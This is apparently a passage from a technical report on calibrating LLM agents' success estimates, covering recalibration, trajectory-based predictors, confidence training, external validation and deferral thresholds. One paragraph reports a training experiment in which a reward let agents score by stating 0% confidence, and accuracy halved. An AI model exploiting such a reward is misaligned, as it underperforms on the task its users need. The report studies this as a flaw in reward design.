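| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | |

The intercept shift accounts for most of the improvement in the Brier score. The slope is also harder to estimate precisely. Even with these 300 tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.77.

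The AUROC stays the same because both corrections keep the tasks in the same order as long as b is positive. A negative b would reverse the order, but b was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

Recalibration therefore can't help the engineer pick better tasks. A gate at 45% on the corrected scale admits the same tasks as a gate at 86% on the stated scale. But if she chooses her threshold from the consequences of success and failure, she needs estimates that match actual success rates. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) makes the same point about deferral. With a gate at 60% and the stated estimates, the engineer would start 200 of the 300 tasks, and 110 would fail. After logistic recalibration she would start none,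 which is right because no group succeeded more than half the time.

One attempt at each task is enough to fit the correction. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that randomness in the outcomes adds the same amount to the average squared error whatever the estimate. Using single results therefore makes the fit noisier but doesn't change which correction is best.

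Temperature scaling fits only the slope b and sets the intercept a to zero. An estimate of 50% therefore stays at 50%, and higher estimates stay above 50%, so the method can't correct the estimates of an agent that states 70% and succeeds 35% of the time. Halfway through the web research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. The ECE was 0.463, equal to the gap between those averages, so the estimates were too high at almost every level. An intercept shift would have removed much of the error.

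### More flexible corrections

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a series of steps that can rise or stay level but never fall. On the mathematics questions in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), it often reduced ECE more than Platt scaling did, because it can follow a calibration curve that bends. It can also fit noise, so it needs more data. If tasks with estimates of 70% succeed 45% of the time, and an equal number with estimates of 80% succeed 40% of the time, isotonic regression gives both groups 42.5% because the steps cannot fall. This ties the two groups, so the AUROC can change slightly.

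A single correction also can't account for errors that differ between kinds of task. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes sorting tasks into clusters and fitting Platt scaling separately in each. This can improve how tasks are ranked by their chance of success. If the agent states 70% for both Python and JavaScript tasks but does better on Python, separate corrections will rank the Python tasks higher. But each cluster needs enough tasks to fit its own correction.

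Full refitting re-estimates the effect of every predictor. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* compares ways to update a model that predicts success in fertility treatment. The original model gave couples who had ICSI, in which a specialist injects a sperm into the egg, about 24% higher odds of a live birth than couples who had ordinary IVF. Logistic recalibration shrank all the effects by about a quarter, reducing this difference to 17%. In the refitted model, there was almost no difference between the two groups. An agent's stated estimate has no visible coefficients to refit, so the nearest equivalent is to fit a new equation that combines the estimate with facts such as the type of task.

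Refitting is more likely to go wrong when data are scarce. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, it never performed better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to do as well. Closed testing can help decide how much to update a model. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction*, on deaths after heart valve implantation, used it to choose between no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and refitting. Closed testing selects refitting only if there is enough evidence that the predictors' effects have changed. Even then, refitting may not bring a useful gain. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, closed testing selected refitting, although the methods performed almost equally well.

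The engineer's correction is a fitted equation, so she has to test it on new tasks. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* states the clinical rule that every recalibrated model needs a further test on new patients.

### Asking for bugs before a probability

Kaddour and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence by changing the prompt. Their adversarial reviewer, unlike their ordinary one, had to search the finished patch for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating its chance of success. One patch that failed was meant to make OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25%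 chance.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, adversarial review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Average fall in estimate for correct patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Average fall in estimate for faulty patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

ECE fell for all three models, but a prompt can lower it just by making a model more pessimistic. Lowering every estimate by the same amount reduces overconfidence without changing the ranking. If estimates drop further for faulty patches than for correct ones, the reviewer has found information that helps tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues separated these effects by comparing the drops for correct and faulty patches, shown in the last two rows.

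GPT's estimates fell almost equally for correct and faulty patches. Its ECE improved by 12 points, about the size of the fall, and its AUROC didn't improve. Taking the lower of the forecast made before the work and the ordinary review gave an ECE of 0.32, nearly as good as the adversarial prompt's. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for faulty patches, and their AUROCs rose, which suggests that looking for bugs gave them new information. But with 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

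Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. Kaddour and colleagues do not describe a separate set of tasks for fitting the scaling, and such a low ECE would be expected if they fitted and scored it on the same 100 tasks. Platt scaling uses logistic regression, which makes the average corrected estimate equal to the success rate in the data it fits. When the original estimates barely separate successes from failures, the corrected estimates all lie close to that average, so fitting alone brings the ECE on those data close to zero.

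It might be fairer to fit the scaling on 50 tasks and score it on the other 50. The success rates of two such halves would typically differ by about 8 percentage points by chance, so an ECE of around 0.08 would be more realistic. That is still much better than 0.30, which supports the conclusion that GPT's adversarial reviews provided no benefit that a formula couldn't also provide.

The adversarial reviews also cost more, at 52 cents each against 23 cents. They need a finished patch, so they can't help the engineer decide whether to start the task. She could ask a forecaster to list the ways an attempt might fail before it gives a probability, but Kaddour and colleagues did not test that.

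### Using the record of a completed run

A correction can use more than the agent's stated confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which estimates the probability of success from the record of a completed run. HTC computes 48 features from the probabilities the model gave to each word or word fragment it wrote. Some features describe how these probabilities changed between steps or how unstable they were within a step, and others describe the first and last steps or the length of the run. A logistic regression then turns the features into the estimate. One version drops the features that contribute little.

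Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks. They used five-fold cross-validation, so each prediction came from an equation fitted to other questions. The table compares the version of HTC with fewer features to a simpler method that averages the word probabilities in the last step and applies temperature scaling. Each cell gives the ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

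| Questions | Last-step probability with temperature scaling | HTC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.071; 0.178; 0.698 | 0.068; 0.140; 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.139; 0.258; 0.610 | 0.102; 0.213; 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.436; 0.278; 0.628 | 0.031; 0.090; 0.644 |

The most striking result, on Humanity's Last Exam, is due in large part to a weak baseline, temperature scaling. The published scores imply that the agent answered about 10% of the questions correctly. Temperature scaling left its average confidence at about 54%, because it can't move estimates from above 50% to below it. Always predicting 10% would have given a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as HTC's. The improvements on the other two benchmarks are better evidence for HTC, because the ranking also improved.

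Corrections that Zhang and colleagues fitted on one benchmark sometimes failed on another. An HTC equation fitted on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, but had an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA. An equation fitted on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, ranked answers on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted there directly (AUROC 0.645), but its estimates were far too high (ECE 0.504). In such a case, fitting a new intercept to a modest number of results could correct most of the error.

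*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested HTC on interactive programming and database tasks with three small open models. HTC ranked runs better than recalibrated word probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task type. But in every combination, one of two methods based on the model's internal activity had a better AUROC and Brier score than HTC. Recalibrated word probabilities had the study's lowest ECE, 0.002, on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's Python runs, but ranked those runs little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.520.

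HTC, like the adversarial prompt, evaluates work the agent has already done, so it can help the engineer decide whether to accept a result but not whether to let the agent start.

### Training on outcomes

Training can change the estimate itself, including one the agent gives at the start. Hathidara trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld. In each of 120 rounds, the agent attempted four tasks six times each and stated its confidence at every step. Each attempt's success or failure became the label for all its steps, so nobody had to label them by hand. For each stated confidence c, the agent received the Brier reward, 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is again 1 for success and 0 for failure.

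The training algorithm compares each attempt with the other five at the same task. It makes an output more likely according to

(success − average success) + (reward − average reward)

If all six attempts fail, the first bracket is zero for each. The second bracket still favours the steps with the lowest confidence, so the agent learns to be doubtful about that task. In the same way, it learns to be confident about tasks on which it always succeeds.

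An agent earns most from the Brier reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is p, the expected reward for stating c is

1 − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, 0.70 by stating 0% and 0.63 by stating 70%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when stating the true probability earns a higher average reward than stating anything else. The similar reward 1 − |c − Y| is not proper, because an agent with a 70% chance of success would earn 0.3 + 0.4c on average and so do best by stating 100%.

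Hathidara also tried six forms of reward on recorded WebShop runs, including the improper one. Their AUROCs were between 0.820 and 0.882, too close to tell apart, while training without a confidence reward reached only 0.559. Proper rewards may still matter, because an improper reward can push the probabilities to extremes while preserving their ranking, which wouldn't change the AUROC.

In the live ALFWorld experiment, four versions of the reward reduced ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 without a clear change in the agent's success rate of about 20%. Much of this reduction came from the agent learning how rare success was. Failed attempts run longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, while the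 trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

The reward partly explains the remaining overconfidence. None of the live versions used the Brier reward alone. Two added a small bonus of 0.4c(1 − c), which is highest at a stated confidence c of 50%, to keep the agent from always stating 0% or 100%. With that bonus, an agent whose true chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4. For a true chance of 5.7%, that is 18%, and the average confidence of these two agents was 16%. The other two versions rewarded variation between estimates instead, and the average confidence fell to about 8%.

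The first three steps show more clearly what the agent learned. The success rate there was 20%, and a constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.161. Training improved the agent's score from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, so it learned slightly more than the overall success rate. At the first step, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The agent improved mainly at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not become detectably better at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart.

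Training helps a gate because the agent recognises hard tasks sooner. If the agent continued only with the half of the tasks on which its average confidence over the first three steps was highest, it would succeed on about 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% after. The untrained agent could already sort tasks this well once it had seen some results from its actions. After training, it showed some of this ability at the first step. Hathidara's baselines did not include Platt scaling, which could have produced much of the fall in ECE but not the better ranking at the first step.

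A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved less clearly. Its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, and the confidence interval for the change included zero.

### When the reward lowers accuracy

Training for calibration can make an agent worse at its task. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One of their rewards gave a point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. An answer with 0% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong, so an agent that always states 0% has no reason to answer correctly.

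With this reward, an agent built on Qwen2.5-3B reached an ECE of 0.091 on one set of questions, down from 0.528 with ordinary training. But it answered only 22% of them correctly, down from 43%. Accuracy fell similarly for other agents, although one built on Qwen2.5-7B became slightly more accurate on the same questions. Hathidara's reward has the same tie at 0% confidence and caused no clear loss of accuracy, so the risk seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

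Xuan and colleagues then changed the reward so that any correct answer earned at least 1 and no wrong answer earned more than 0. The agent's accuracy recovered to 45.5%, but its ECE rose to 0.303. Stating the true probability still earns the most on average if errors in confidence are penalized equally after right and wrong answers, because a bonus for being right doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The AUROC rose from 0.600 with ordinary training to 0.699, which no single recalibration formula could achieve. The advantage in ECE is less certain, because the researchers compared their method only with temperature scaling at a fixed setting that they hadn't fitted to the data.

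### How tools affect overconfidence

An agent's tools can also change how much correction it needs. Before the training experiments, Xuan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools described only in the prompt, and with tools it had been trained to use. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
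|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running Python code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something plausible, which the model may mistake for support, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. The search questions were about facts and the Python questions were about mathematics, which may explain part of the difference. Even with Python, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still at least 87%.

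These estimates came from one small model after it had done the work, and tools may affect forecasts made beforehand differently. The engineer still has reason to check her correction when she gives the agent a new tool. A formula she fitted while the agent could run code might correct too little once it relies on search.

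## External validation on new tasks, settings and agents

The engineer has fitted a correction to past tasks and checked it on other tasks from the same repositories. She doesn't yet know whether it will still work next year, in another company's code, with different tools or after the provider replaces the model. Each of these changes can make the correction wrong in a different way.

### Internal and external validation

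*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) calls a test internal if it uses patients from the same population as the model's development data, for example after a random split. An external test uses new patients. It is temporal if they come from the same place at a later time, and geographic if they come from somewhere else. The last two rows of the table below extend the scheme to changes that matter for agents.

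| Test | In medicine | For an agent's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Patients held back from the original dataset | Tasks held back at random from the same repositories |
| Temporal | Later patients at the same hospital | The same team's later tasks |
| Geographic | Patients at another hospital | Another company's tasks |
| New equipment | Another scanner or laboratory method | Another set of tools, prompt or step budget |
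| New agent | No close counterpart | Another model version |

A new model version changes both the estimates and the success rate, so the engineer can carry over only what she built around the model: the correction, the threshold and the prompt used to get the estimates.

External validation means applying a model as its developers specified it. Riley and colleagues stress that it does not involve refitting the model. The engineer should therefore finalize her prompt, correction and threshold before she looks at any new results.

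By this standard, Hathidara's trained agents have had only an internal test, on household tasks from the same game that were held back from training. Hathidara also repeated the training in TextWorld, which the paper reports as a transfer. That tests whether the training method works in a second game, not whether confidence learned in one game is accurate in another. A similar attempt in the simulated shop was inconclusive because the trained agent succeeded in only 1.6% of its attempts.

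Even an internal test can be too easy if researchers split the data by attempt instead of by task. If five attempts at a task are in the training data and a sixth is in the test data, a predictor can score well by remembering the task. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) avoids this by keeping all attempts at a task on the same side of the split.

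### Why one good test is not enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated", however well it did in an external test. A single test covers only one place and period, while patients and the ways doctors measure predictors and outcomes differ between places and change over time.

As an example of differences between patients, they use a model that predicts death in hospital from Covid-19. Researchers tested it on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. The last column below gives 95% prediction intervals, the ranges in which the result for a new cohort should fall.

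| Measure | Average over the cohorts | Range expected in a new cohort |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The number of deaths at a new hospital could therefore be less than a quarter of what the model predicts, or almost double. For an agent with an average estimate of 40%, the same range would mean a success rate between 9% and 76%. The slope is more predictable because its whole range is below 1. The model's predicted risks are therefore likely to be too extreme at a new hospital, but nobody can tell in advance whether they will be too high or too low overall.

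Differences in how common a disease is don't fully explain such errors. *Calibration*, by Van Calster and colleagues, describes a model of coronary artery disease built from data on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% of 4,888 patients had it. If nothing else had changed, the model's predicted risks should have been too low there, but they were too high and too extreme. The intercept of −1.04 implies an average predicted risk of roughly 65%. Similarly, an engineer can't work out how to adjust her agent's estimates just from knowing that it succeeds more often in one repository than in another, because she also needs to compare the estimates with the results.

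Differences in how data are collected can also cause problems. Researchers trained a model to detect hip fractures on X-ray images, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split. When they tested it on fractures and non-fractures matched by the patients' age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently relied on the circumstances of the scan, which can predict fractures at one hospital but not at another. All the images came from the original dataset, so the study didn't test the model at a new hospital, but it does show why the model might perform worse there.

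An agent's estimate could depend on circumstances in the same way. Suppose one company's senior developers write long, precise bug reports and mostly report easy bugs. An agent that gives higher estimates to longer reports will rank tasks well there, but may do no better than chance at a company where everyone fills in the same form. The engineer could check for this by comparing the agent's estimates for successes and failures among reports of similar length from the same developers.

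Better information can also make predictions worse. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model may perform less well on patients whom doctors measured more carefully than the patients in its development data. The same could happen to the engineer's correction. If she fitted it to estimates that the agent made from bug reports alone, it will pull them strongly towards the average, because such estimates predict the result poorly. Once the agent can read the code too, its high and low estimates may be more reliable, and the old correction would pull them too close to the average.

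Outcomes depend on who judges them. When seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on 52 of them. Reviewers at two companies may likewise disagree about whether a patch is good enough, so an agent could submit identical patches to both and have a different success rate at each.

A change of place or time usually harms a model's calibration more than its discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject calling a model valid because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, a criterion with no scientific basis. They also doubt that journals should require an external test in every paper that presents a new model, since developers could pick the one setting where their model does well.

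Few clinical prediction models are externally validated after publication. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed 109 papers that presented new models and found later external validations for 18 of them. They also asked the developers whether doctors used the models. Of the 34 who replied, 17 said yes, but only four of those 17 models had been externally validated.

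### How the mix of tasks changes AUROC

AUROC can fall even when estimates haven't become worse. Suppose an agent works for two companies and always states its true chance of success.

| | Estimates | Overall success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, easy and hard tasks | 90% for half, 10% for half | 50% | 0.90 |
| Company B, similar tasks | 60% for half, 40% for half | 50% | 0.60 |

At company A, 90% of the successes have the high estimate and 90% of the failures have the low one. If we pick a success and a failure at random, the success has the higher estimate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The same calculation for company B gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. The agent's estimates are exactly right at both companies, but company B's tasks are so alike in difficulty that the estimates don't separate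 successes from failures well. A gate would therefore be less useful there.

The estimates themselves show how much of a fall to expect. If they were all correct, task i would succeed and task j would fail with probability pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), so the expected AUROC is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)h(pᵢ, pⱼ) ÷ Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums run over all ordered pairs of different tasks, and h is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, 0 if it is lower and one half if they are equal. If the observed AUROC at company B were 0.55, the mix of tasks would account for 0.30 of the fall from 0.90, and poorer ranking for the other 0.05. The calculation assumes the estimates are accurate, so an overconfident agent's estimates need correcting first.

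The median AUROC of 104 models for cardiovascular disease fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data from clinical trials. Trials tend to admit patients who resemble each other, and adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the narrower mix of patients, and the rest was a real loss of performance.

A change in the mix of tasks can also make an agent's estimates miscalibrated. The invented agent's 70% estimates were right on average when it had equal numbers of Python and JavaScript tasks. It does worse on JavaScript, so at a company with four JavaScript tasks for every Python task, its success rate would be only 61%.

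### One predictor, ten agents

The most detailed test on unfamiliar agents evaluates an outside predictor of their success, not the agents' own estimates. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) used 4,989 recorded runs of ten models attempting the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After each step of a run, the predictor reads the task, the agent's actions and the responses to them, then gives separate probabilities of success and failure. A rule stops the run as soon as either probability reaches 95%, which saves the computation needed to finish it.

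Cao trained the predictor on nine models and applied it unchanged to a tenth, repeating this with each of the ten models held out in turn. The rule stopped 2,822 runs early. Among those it stopped as likely successes, the predicted chance of success was on average only 2 percentage points above the actual success rate. But for GPT-5 mini, the predicted chance was about 97%, while only 78% of the 235 such runs succeeded. Among runs the rule stopped as likely failures, the predicted chance of failure was on average 11 percentage points too high.

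Part of the error arises because some agents succeed more often than others. A predictor that has seen mostly strong agents will expect too much of a weak one. Cao corrected for this by multiplying the predicted odds of success by

r = (odds of success for the new agent) ÷ (odds of success for the training agents)

For example, if the training agents succeed on 70% of tasks and the new one on 50%, r is the ratio of their odds, 1 ÷ 2.33, or 0.43. Multiplying by r changes a predicted chance of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, to odds of about 8 to 1, or 89%. The correction requires the new agent's actual success rate, so it can help explain an error but not prevent one. It reduced the average error for predicted failures from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but the error for GPT-5 mini's predicted successes only from 18.6 to 14.2 points.

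Each agent in this test had a slightly different predictor, because each predictor was trained on a different set of nine models. To rule that out as the cause of differences between agents, Cao also left out two models at a time and applied one predictor to both, for all 45 possible pairs. After the correction for success rates, the median difference between the two models' errors was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 points for predicted failures. Both were below the 5-point threshold that Cao had set in advance as evidence of widespread differences.

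Two of the 20 combinations of model and prediction stood out from the rest. Cao then looked for the same two errors in TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, using new predictors and 15,889 runs by 29 models.

| | GPT-5 mini, predicted success | Claude Opus 4.6, predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Median error on SWE-bench Verified | 13.8 points too high | 11.1 points too high |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.7 to 15.9 | 5.1 to 14.9 |
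| Training groups that gave an error in the same direction | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| Early stops on TerminalBench | 0 | 45 |
| Error on TerminalBench | Not measurable | 6.2 points too high (−10.9 to 25.6) |

Neither error replicated on TerminalBench, but the test had little chance of ruling them out. The predictor's confidence that GPT-5 mini would succeed was never high enough to stop a run. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes both zero and the 11 points from SWE-bench Verified.

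The nine tests of GPT-5 mini each used a different group of training models, but all used the same recorded runs, so they are not fully independent. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the choice of training models caused the error, but new runs might give a different figure. Cao also picked out the two combinations because their errors were large, and this kind of selection tends to exaggerate the errors.

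The test was external for agents but not for tasks. All ten models attempted the same 500 tasks, and the predictor could read the task descriptions, so it may have learned from nine models which tasks were hard for the tenth. An engineer with a new model and a new repository would have no such results for the predictor to learn from. Even in these favourable conditions, the average result was good but the 95% threshold worked badly for one of the ten models. Cao recommends checking each new agent directly before relying on such a threshold.

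### Carrying self-estimates to other benchmarks

Self-estimates could differ more between agents than Cao's predictions did, because each model produces its own. The best evidence on whether training makes them reliable on unfamiliar material comes from exam-style questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model stated its confidence before it began to reason and again after it had answered. The training compared the first figure with the share of correct answers over several attempts at the problem, and the second with the result of that one attempt.

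They then tested the models on other subjects. Their method had the lowest ECE and the best Brier score of the confidence-training methods compared on GPQA's science questions and TriviaQA's trivia questions, and it was competitive on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Giving each figure its own target helped most on these unfamiliar benchmarks. However, a method can outperform others and still be inaccurate, and Cao cites the study as evidence that calibration gets worse outside the training subject.

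Xuan and colleagues tested their search agents on 1,000 factual questions from a benchmark not used in training. Training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68% across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and it clearly improved calibration on the new benchmark. But the new questions still had short factual answers that the agents could look up, and the agents stated their confidence after doing the work.

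Fitting a correction to several kinds of task may help it work on new ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted their calibrator, which reads the record of a finished run, to seven benchmarks together and applied it to GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. The table gives results for the version with all 48 features.

| Data used to fit the calibrator | ECE on GAIA | Brier score | AUROC |
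|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Reasoning questions | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| All seven benchmarks | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| GAIA itself | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |

Fitting a calibrator to the pooled benchmarks halved the ECE. It also did better than fitting one to GAIA directly, perhaps because 48 features are too many for one small benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues let the method drop weak features, the GAIA calibrator had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) than the pooled one, but the pooled one still had the lower ECE.

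A predictor can still rank runs well in an environment absent from its training data. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes a language model trained as a critic that, like Cao's predictor, judges other agents from outside. The critic was trained without any runs from ALFWorld, but when tested there it distinguished well between successful and failed runs for every agent tested.

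No published study appears to have fitted a correction to agents' pre-execution estimates on one benchmark and tested it unchanged on another. The averages that Suvarna and colleagues report for command-line tasks allow a rough check. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 80% on average and succeeded 42% of the time, so the intercept shift is about

logit(0.42) − logit(0.80) = −0.32 − 1.39 = −1.71

On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen's average forecast was 63%. Applying the same shift from TBLite lowers that to 24%, close to its actual success rate of 22%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two models, first with each model's own TBLite shift and then with Qwen's.

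| Model | Average forecast on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | With its own shift | With Qwen's shift | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77% | 60% | 38% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 19% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 24% | 24% | 22% |

Each model's own correction worked almost perfectly on harder tasks, but Qwen3.5-9B's correction was badly wrong for the other models. Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, so switching from Qwen to Tmax resembles an ordinary upgrade. A company that made this switch and kept Qwen's correction would expect a success rate of 19% and get 32%.

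The check is crude because it treats every forecast as equal to the average, and it doesn't show whether the corrected forecasts are right for particular tasks. Both benchmarks also use command-line tasks and the same harness, so the correction could work much less well for web research or another company's code. But the check suggests that the engineer should worry more about a new model than about somewhat harder tasks of the same kind.

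### Testing a correction before relying on it

If the engineer has results from several repositories, she can estimate how well her correction will work in one she hasn't seen. She leaves out one repository, fits the correction to the others, applies it unchanged to the one she left out, and repeats this for each repository. This procedure is called internal–external cross-validation, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend it for clinical models, with hospitals or studies in place of repositories. Here are invented results for six repositories of similar size.

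| Repository left out | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average corrected estimate minus success rate, in points | −8 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

On average, the corrected estimates are 3 points too high, which sounds harmless. The range to expect in a seventh repository is approximately

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation of the results (8.6 points), k is the number of repositories, and t is 2.57 for six of them. This gives 3 ± 24, or from 21 points too low to 27 points too high. An average estimate of 50% in the new repository could therefore go with a success rate anywhere from 23% to 71%. The confidence interval for the average error, from −6 to 12, is much narrower, but it describes repositories in general and not the next one.

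Collecting more tasks from the same six repositories would narrow the range only slightly, because most of the spread comes from differences between repositories. Using 20 repositories would help somewhat, shrinking the margin from 24 points to about 18 if the standard deviation stayed the same. The engineer should also do this calculation for the slope and the AUROC.

An evaluator should choose which data to leave out of fitting based on the change she expects. Leaving out repositories doesn't test the correction on a new model. To test that, she would have to leave out each model in turn. If she expects both to change, she should test on tasks and models that are both missing from the fitting data. Repositories from one company may share conventions and tools, so a vendor that wants to sell the agent to other companies should leave out whole companies.

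A range of 48 points is too wide to show whether the correction can be trusted in a particular repository. Van Calster and colleagues advise a local validation study before anyone uses a model in a new place. For an agent, the engineer can take recent tasks whose solutions her team already knows and restore the code and its history to their state before each fix. She then records the agent's estimates before letting it attempt every task, including those with low estimates, in a copy of the system. With 100 independent tasks, the margin of error on the success rate is at most about 10 points, which is small enough to detect an error of 27 points but not one of 5.

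If the correction fails this test, she can fit a new intercept to these tasks and check it on another batch. She can also give the same tasks to the next model version before she switches to it, to see whether her old correction still works.

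## Turning a probability into a decision to attempt or defer

Even with a well-tested estimate, an engineer deciding whether the agent should go ahead also has to consider what she gains if it succeeds and what she loses if it fails. A 40% chance of success may be good enough for a cosmetic fix but far too low for a change to a payment system.

### The threshold

Let G be the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure, both compared with deferring the task. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, while deferring is worth zero by definition. The attempt is therefore the better choice when

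p > L / (L + G)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same threshold for doctors, from the benefit of treating someone who has a disease and the loss from treating someone who doesn't. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. It is 50% if a failure does as much harm as a success does good, and 90% if a failure does nine times as much harm.

Suppose a colleague would take $100 worth of time to fix a bug, and an attempt by the agent costs $5. A success saves $95. A failure costs the $5 plus perhaps $30 of the colleague's time to reject the patch, and the colleague still has to fix the bug. An attempt is worthwhile on average if its probability of success is above 35/(35 + 95), or 27%. If faulty patches sometimes reached customers and raised the average loss from a failure to $950, this threshold would be 91%. The threshold also rises when deferral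 gets cheaper. If a more reliable agent could fix the bug for $20, a success by the first agent would save only $15, and the threshold would be 35/(35 + 15), or 70%.

The same logic appears in Chow (1970), *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which sets out when a pattern recognition system should refuse to classify an example. In the version given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error costs 1, a refusal costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. The system should refuse if its most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − c. Compared with refusing, a correct answer gains c and an error loses 1 − c, so the formula above gives the same threshold:

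(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c) = 1 − c

Under Chow's rule, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the system should answer whenever the probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent that states 0.96 when its true chance is 0.88 therefore still makes the right decision at that threshold.

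### Net benefit and the decision curve

At a threshold t, one failure cancels t/(1 − t) successes, because that fraction equals L/G. Net benefit counts the agent's successes and subtracts its failures at this rate:

NB(t) = (attempted successes ÷ all tasks) − (attempted failures ÷ all tasks) × t/(1 − t)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that net benefit is measured in true positives, which for an agent are successes. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth the same as 7 successes and no failures for every 100 tasks. If each success gains $95, that is $6.65 per task.

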